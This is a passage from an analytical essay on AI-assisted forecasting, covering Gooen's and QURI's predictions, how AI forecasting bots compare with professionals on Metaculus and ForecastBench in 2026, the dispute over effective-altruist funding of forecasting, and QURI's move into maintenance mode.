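Gooen thought the most likely failure was that nonprofit projects would achieve nothing. Startups might do the work first, or AI companies might build into their models what nonprofits were adding through "scaffolding", the software around a model that gives it tools and a procedure to follow. He also worried that authoritarian governments could use better forecasts to control people, and that companies could use them to exploit customers. AI developers might use them to speed up their work, but he thought this was unlikely to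 be the net effect, because that would require developers to get smarter about building AI without getting much smarter about making it safe. This seems too optimistic, because a company can understand a danger and still rush ahead for fear of falling behind its rivals.

One commenter doubted that forecasts would ever enter live decisions, because someone must first turn each option into a conditional question, then forecast it accurately, and then persuade the decision maker to use the answer. The commenter described a foreign government that has refused for two decades to sign an agreement with the United States. A forecaster might give it a 10 percent chance of signing within a year. A new ambassador then meets every member of parliament individually, and the government signs. The forecast was reasonable, but the agreement depended on someone thinking of the plan. Gooen accepted that AI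 would struggle for some time to beat people at some kinds of invention, but thought it could automate plenty of more generic strategic work.

### How those expectations look in late 2026

Gooen had predicted gradual gains, with AI forecasters slowly coming to dominate open platforms such as Metaculus. The site regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gave these scores, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

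| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The bots lost ground in the first half of 2025, but Gooen was right about the direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

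In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from that benchmark, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark's human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where professionals still compete.

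A different weakness is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price. An entrant can therefore do well on those questions largely by copying it. AI has caught up with top forecasters on ordinary questions, but that doesn't mean it can add much to what traders already know.

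The sceptical commenter's point about conditional questions has held up better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

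Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, a forecaster will correctly link their victory with a bad economy, even though voting for them didn't cause it. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that lets them reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

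Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself, the subject effective altruists would act on most quickly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Alexander counted this among a series of underestimates, though some experts he consulted saw no special problem.

Gooen's worry about scaffolding looks justified too. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) said the specialized forecasters were usually ordinary frontier models with scaffolding. By November he estimated that ordinary models were only about six months behind. Scaffolding helps, but a nonprofit that builds it may have only a few months before the next model performs as well without it.

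### AI advisers, and whether people will listen

In 2025 Gooen extended the argument from forecasting to what he called "AI intellectuals", systems that could do the strategic analysis now done by consultants, think-tank researchers and public commentators. He pointed out that the analysts his own community trusts work mostly from public information, which AI can also read. He wasn't persuaded that humans have a "secret sauce" that AI can't copy. He expected each stage of progress to be useful, just as driver assistance is useful long before a car can drive itself. He thought a system twice as good as the best human intellectuals could be safer to take advice from than they are, and that people could then ask it whether to build a stronger one.

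A commenter replied that answers to questions like "What is Microsoft doing wrong?" are hard to test, so people might never trust the system enough to use it. Gooen said people should be equally suspicious of human experts, most of whom would refuse to be tested. One test he suggested was to have the AI predict what particular experts would say after deliberating, as in the Samantha scheme. He also expected a decent system to forecast about as well as Metaculus users who spend ten hours on a question. AI has since roughly met that standard on ordinary questions, but the commenter was asking about questions that never resolve.

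Gooen didn't expect the benefits to arrive quickly. He wrote that few people look for accurate analysis and that improving an organization's broad strategy by 20 percent might raise its profits by only 0.5 percent. He added that leaders' bad major decisions often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness rather than a lack of intelligence. In 2021 he had called it "highly unusual" for people to know what to do and not do it. The newer view is more believable, but it weakens the case for forecasting tools, since a more accurate forecast won't remove a conflict of interest.

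*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is speculative fiction about how this could go badly. It is set in 2028 and assumes that humanity broadly succeeds in aligning AI. People choose reasoning systems that fit their politics, such as DR-MAGA or DR-JUSTICE. Few use the most accurate system, because it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. At first its supporters win money by betting against the other systems. Then all the systems start to give the same answers about precise, near-term facts, while the losing ones shift to worldviews in which the bets don't matter or the claims can't be tested. The systems compete for people who are still undecided, and most users end up permanently committed to their system.

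The story is a serious problem for Gooen's own approach. Forecasting scores reward accuracy only on questions with visible outcomes, and in the story people shift their disagreements to other questions. Sampled evaluation was supposed to cover those, but it needs a judge whom all sides trust, and there is no such judge by that point in the story.

### Two small tools

In December 2025, QURI released a more modest tool, RoastMyPost, which uses AI to check a blog post's facts, links, arithmetic and stated probabilities, and to look for fallacies. QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost* said the tool had a significant rate of false alarms and suited people who would check the results themselves. One early user found that it flagged a claim as unscientific when the article was criticizing that claim, and that almost none of its flags called for an edit. Another found it useful for reviewing research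 despite its cluttered interface. It may help careful writers catch embarrassing mistakes, but readers can't yet rely on it to decide whom to trust.

The other idea that month, *Opinion Fuzzing*, addresses the problem that a language model's answer can change with a small change in wording. The user asks a question many times, varying the wording, the model and the persona the model adopts, then studies how the answers differ. In a hypothetical example about US solar capacity, 20 wordings, 5 models and 4 personas produce 400 answers. Asking whether a target "is achievable" raises the estimates there by about 12 percentage points, a bias that asking only once would not reveal.

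Gooen estimated that 400 short queries would cost between 11 cents and $3.80 at 2025 prices, depending on the model. Even at the top price, the foundation with 1,000 projects would pay $3,800, less than a fifth of its $20,000 bill for human forecasts. But models share much of their training data, so they can give nearly the same wrong answer. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. A team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026, far worse than the team of the best ten.

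### Where Forethought agrees and differs

Gooen fears that AI companies will overtake nonprofits. This leads to much the same advice as Forethought's criteria, under which donors should avoid funding work that better models or ordinary commerce would deliver anyway. Both of his December tools look weak by that standard, because a better model can check a blog post without special software, and competitive forecasters already average several models for their own benefit.

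They differ more over questions whose answers are hard to check. Forethought's proposed experiments on argument come closer than Gooen's tools to addressing the problem in his lock-in story. A reader of Forethought's newsletter was more concerned with power, arguing that once AI makes research cheap, the decisive question is who controls the systems that filter and rank claims. On that view, donors should examine who owns an AI forecaster as carefully as they examine its scores.

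## The dispute over whether forecasting tools deserve charitable money

In February 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made forecasting an official grant area, as Tereick announced in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024). The decision started a debate about how much forecasting achieves. Gooen and the forecaster Eli Lifland argued about this, first in a long EA Forum thread and then on a podcast. In their summary of the podcast, they called better "epistemic infrastructure" important but left open how to build it. They also noted that people disagreed about forecasting's importance partly because it was unclear what counts as forecasting.

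A bigger argument followed in 2026. It is unclear whether Gooen took part, and the main defences of forecasting came from other people.

### Abramovitch's case against the funding

Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argued against his own interest in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, since he would gain status if effective altruists thought forecasting skill was useful. He had spent about a year as the top forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, which uses real money. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

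Abramovitch estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and that people had put in thousands of person-years. For the movement's other spending, he could cite results such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. But he knew of very few cases where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about anything the movement cares about. Funders sometimes defend speculative grants as "hits-based giving", in which one huge success makes up for many failures. Abramovitch replied that a funder who reasons this way has to stop when the hits don't come.

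Abramovitch thought forecasting's supporters were making the same mistake as blockchain enthusiasts, who start from a tool and look for problems it might solve. He argued that if forecasts were so valuable, donors would mostly be hiring forecasting teams or subsidizing prediction markets on important questions. Instead they had paid for platforms and tools, including Squiggle, QURI's programming language for uncertain estimates. He attributed this to effective altruist culture, saying that forecasting is a fun game that suits effective altruists and that someone who moves a market from 57 to 53 percent can feel they have improved the world's epistemics.

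The $100 million figure is rough. A representative of the Swift Centre, which helps organizations use forecasts in their decisions, said it had not received the millions that Abramovitch attributed to it, and Abramovitch accepted the correction. Another reader estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of longtermist and AI funding, and thought even this included work quite unlike ordinary forecasting platforms, such as AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. But even $50 million would be enough money to expect results from. QURI's share was small, since it mostly asked funders for much less than $1 million a year, or well under $7 million over seven years.

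### The replies

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who founded it with Philip Tetlock and others, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential.

His clearest public example was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. The forecasts implied that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better benchmarks and told the institute that these findings had played a role in the decision. The chief executive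 also listed citations in the International AI Safety Report, the *New York Times* and *The Economist*.

He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it, and that superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated AI progress. He was still optimistic, mainly because he expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

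Several people took positions in between. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, agreed with Abramovitch that forecasting had a higher status among effective altruists than the evidence justified. The researcher, who is also a superforecaster, doubted that further gains in precision were worth funding, because no important institution would act differently on a 63 percent forecast than on a 65 percent one. The researcher thought the process of forecasting was a better reason to fund it. Before Founders Pledge helped start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the researcher interviewed people about the idea. Almost all of them saw good forecasts as a side effect of writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into parts.

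The Swift Centre's representative also thought forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it for platforms and research. The representative said funders had neglected the work of helping institutions apply forecasts, and people then concluded from the poor results that forecasting was useless. The centre earns most of its income from organizations that want this help, and at the time was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy.

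### Whether forecasts change decisions

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, gave the most concrete example of a use for forecasting. She thought Abramovitch was probably right about most of the projects he had in mind, but that his claim was far too broad. She would no longer run an experiment without forecasts, because they help her decide how many people to recruit.

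Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample. Under standard assumptions, a researcher needs about 390 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 in each to detect an effect half that size. If forecasters expect the smaller effect, the researcher can recruit more people or drop the study, either of which is better than paying for an experiment too small to detect it.

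Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would be more informative than asking a crowd. Vivalt replied that asking three people is also forecasting, and that research shows how to do it better. In her work, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60 percent, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60 percent, which would leave about 16 percent of the original. She added that as few as five forecasts capture much of the benefit of averaging. Her findings support research on how to combine forecasts, but the last one also helps Abramovitch's case against platforms, because a funder can email five informed people.

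The evidence about larger decisions is thinner. The tournament only "partially inspired" Coefficient Giving's request for benchmark proposals, and Coefficient Giving might have made the request anyway. Advice to AI companies and ministers could matter much more, but outsiders can't check it, and the people who describe it earn their living from it. The Swift Centre's paying clients are better evidence because they are spending their own money, though organizations also buy a lot of consulting that has no effect. Sempere (2026), Gooen's former colleague at QURI, was sceptical about prediction markets in particular, writing in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that they have trouble connecting to real decisions and may therefore turn into casinos.

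Vivalt was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions and knew of no earlier one. To settle the dispute, a trial would need to separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the discussion around them. Suppose a foundation has 300 borderline grant proposals. Its staff could decide 100 in the usual way, 100 after a structured discussion of what might go wrong, and 100 after the same discussion with forecasts added. If the forecasts add nothing to the discussion, the Founders Pledge researcher is right that the benefit comes from the process. The foundation would also have to find out how the projects turned out, since a forecast can make a decision worse. That would require funding a few of the rejected proposals, chosen at random.

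### How to count benefits that spread widely

The institute's chief executive thought Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison. Hens and malaria deaths are easy to count, but forecasting research benefits many people a little, and nobody can trace all its effects. He thought it was more like a policy think tank or Our World in Data, which publishes statistics for anyone to use. Philanthropists and governments spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on working out what to believe.

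The comparison is fair, but it isn't a reason to fund forecasting over other research with diffuse benefits. In the thread under Abramovitch's post, one reader observed that little was left of the institute's defence without its arguments about AI, and concluded that funders should judge the institute against other AI safety grants, which is a harder test. The chief executive broadly agreed. He said the institute shows its confidential case studies to its funders and sets targets for prominent citations.

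Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's research while explaining why its author now expects fast AI progress to continue. The research has therefore reached someone who runs an organization that directs over $1 billion a year, but the letter cites it to show that AI systems reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions. That finding is useful, but a minister would still have to decide whom to believe.

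Vivalt suggested pooling the confidential cases and roughly estimating their value. She was confident that organizations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year. If, for example, forecasts inform 1 percent of that spending and make it 1 percent more effective, the gain is worth $10 million a year, or $1 million if the improvement is only 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured either percentage, and Vivalt expected that most interested organizations would do nothing substantial with the forecasts. Abramovitch distrusted any argument that multiplies a small chance by a big number, and that caution seems right here.

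Several readers complained that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi are used largely for gambling, and a forecaster at the Swift Centre was unsure whether prediction markets do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to subsidizing betting markets, but it has little bearing on Squiggle or on a panel of experts.

Gooen's 2018 scheme for evaluating a random sample would suit this question well. An evaluator with access to the confidential material could examine 20 forecasting grants and 20 other AI grants, all picked at random, and estimate what each one changed. Random selection matters because grantees present their best cases.

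### Whether cheap AI forecasts make funded tools unnecessary

The institute expects that policy researchers will soon be able to ask an AI system the exact question they care about, give it confidential documents and get a forecast with detailed reasons. An AI system can also answer huge numbers of conditional questions, which would bore human forecasters, and help find the point on which two sides disagree. Vivalt thought that even if people continue to ignore forecasts, AI systems might use them in their own work.

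Professional forecasters on Metaculus were still beating individual bots in May 2026, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), but the bots have been improving. As they catch up, the case for paying human crowds and running platforms for them weakens. There would still be other work to fund. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving asked for AI tools that split a vague question into ones that forecasters can answer, or that explain a forecast to a decision maker. It also asked for tools that build forecasting models, citing QURI's SquiggleAI as an existing example, and for tests of how soundly AI models reason. It expected companies to fix glaring factual errors but to leave subtler biases that don't hurt sales.

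Gooen was less confident about the commercial value of his own software, Squiggle. He thought it had a lot going for it, but he wasn't sure it now offered enough to a large company, especially as language models improved. A model that writes ordinary code can already simulate an uncertain estimate, so a specialized language has to offer something more, such as calculations that people find easier to read and check. Cheap AI therefore shifts the case for funding away from Squiggle and most platforms and toward tests and links to decision makers.

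As the price of forecasts falls, their use should grow without subsidies if expense kept them out of decisions. If officials still ignore forecasts that cost almost nothing, Abramovitch was probably right that the field began with a tool instead of a problem. Funders could test particular tools sooner by randomly giving some analysts a general AI model and others the same model plus a forecasting tool, then comparing the accuracy of their estimates and the quality of their recommendations.

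### Whether there is time

The Founders Pledge researcher thought it was much too early to know whether the grants had worked. The institute's chief executive likewise said that efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision makers had mostly begun in the last few years. Abramovitch didn't accept that the field was still at an early stage.

If transformative AI is close, waiting does more harm, but how much depends on the project. The institute is questioning a panel of experts repeatedly to learn who forecasts AI well. If it needs two years to find out and the decisive choices come in five, policymakers will have three years to use the answer. A programming language that takes ten years to spread would come too late to help. Gooen accepted in 2021 that his wider programme would probably matter little if AGI were five years away.

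Donors could go through past forecasting grants and record how long each project took to influence its first documented decision. No study can establish how much time donors have, but new grants can make sense even on short timelines if the typical delay is one year, and mostly can't if it is six. Donors could also announce in advance what result they expect and by when, which would address Abramovitch's complaint about bets that never end.

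### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had meanwhile closed its Forecasting Fund. It had asked for AI proposals by 6 February 2026 and planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on them. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. It lists the fund as inactive from 30 March, but says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

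Neither the announcement nor the fund's page gives a reason. A general shortage of money is unlikely, because the chief executive wrote in a letter dated 12 March that nearly every fund has a higher budget in 2026. A commenter on Abramovitch's post reported that the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, but the fund's page gives no total to confirm this. If that figure is right, the fund's grants were less than 1.6 percent of the money Coefficient Giving directed that year.

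One reader thought the closure might improve forecasting grants, since they would presumably now have to meet the same criteria as a fund's other grants. Abramovitch was pleased but still expected Coefficient Giving to grant at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had also supported QURI, is closing too. Its replacement from EA Funds will focus on technical AI safety and AI governance, with forecasting as a supporting field. Forecasters can still get funding, but more of it now comes from funders focused mainly on AI.

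### QURI in maintenance mode

QURI stopped new research and development in June 2026. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen wrote that he had felt particularly constrained by compute budgets and had become more concerned about short timelines. Google DeepMind offered him work on AI safety, and after much deliberation he decided that taking it had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. He thought he was unlikely to return full time.

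| Project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guesstimate | Calculating with ranges | Continues |
| Squiggle and Squiggle Hub | Writing and sharing uncertain estimates | Continue |
| RoastMyPost | Checking blog posts with AI | Continues |
| Foretold.io | Recording forecasts | Ends |
| Metaforecast | Searching forecasts from many platforms | Ends |
| Longterm Wiki | AI-written reference site | Unmaintained since May 2026 |

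QURI will pay for hosting and security updates for the tools that continue, and review outside contributions when it can. Foretold.io and Metaforecast had already stopped working some time before. The announcement doesn't mention Longterm Wiki, Gooen's last main project. QURI has no full-time employees left, but it has enough committed money for at least four years of basic maintenance, and Gooen remains president of its board.

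Gooen wrote that impactful researchers still use Guesstimate and Squiggle. He didn't give user numbers or describe any decision the tools had changed, so the announcement doesn't provide the evidence Abramovitch wanted. But it was a farewell note, and nobody had asked him for an evaluation.

When a reader offered to take over QURI with about $1 million over two years, Gooen said he would be excited to see the results but didn't know how easily the reader could raise the money. QURI had found fundraising "definitely not trivial" even for much smaller sums. Most EA funders now concentrate on areas like technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving had taken an interest in his kind of work, but the FTX fund and Coefficient's forecasting programme both closed fairly quickly. He thought new money from Anthropic and similar sources might change this,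 but hadn't seen it happen. He also doubted that QURI had much to hand over besides its software, a simple brand and a niche community.

The same reader asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle hadn't worked as businesses. Gooen answered that the market was small and that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the product. He also had no obvious cofounder to run the business side. He mainly wanted to help effective altruist and rationalist researchers, which he found more motivating than selling to companies.

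For these reasons, QURI's closing is weak evidence about Gooen's thesis. An event counts against a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is false, and a small nonprofit that depends on yearly grants and one founder may well close either way. Suppose such an organization has a 60 percent chance of closing within seven years if its thesis is wrong and a 45 percent chance if it is right. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the thesis should then drop to about 43 percent after the closing. The funders' exits are also hard to interpret. The FTX Future Fund closed because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, which had nothing to do with forecasting.

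Gooen's own choice is a little more informative, since he knew QURI's prospects better than anyone. But he was comparing one job offer with another year of running a small organization short of computing power. QURI also mostly built tools and studied forecasting. It never did the broad ranking of interventions that he called for in 2021, so its closing can't show whether that ranking would have been worth paying for.
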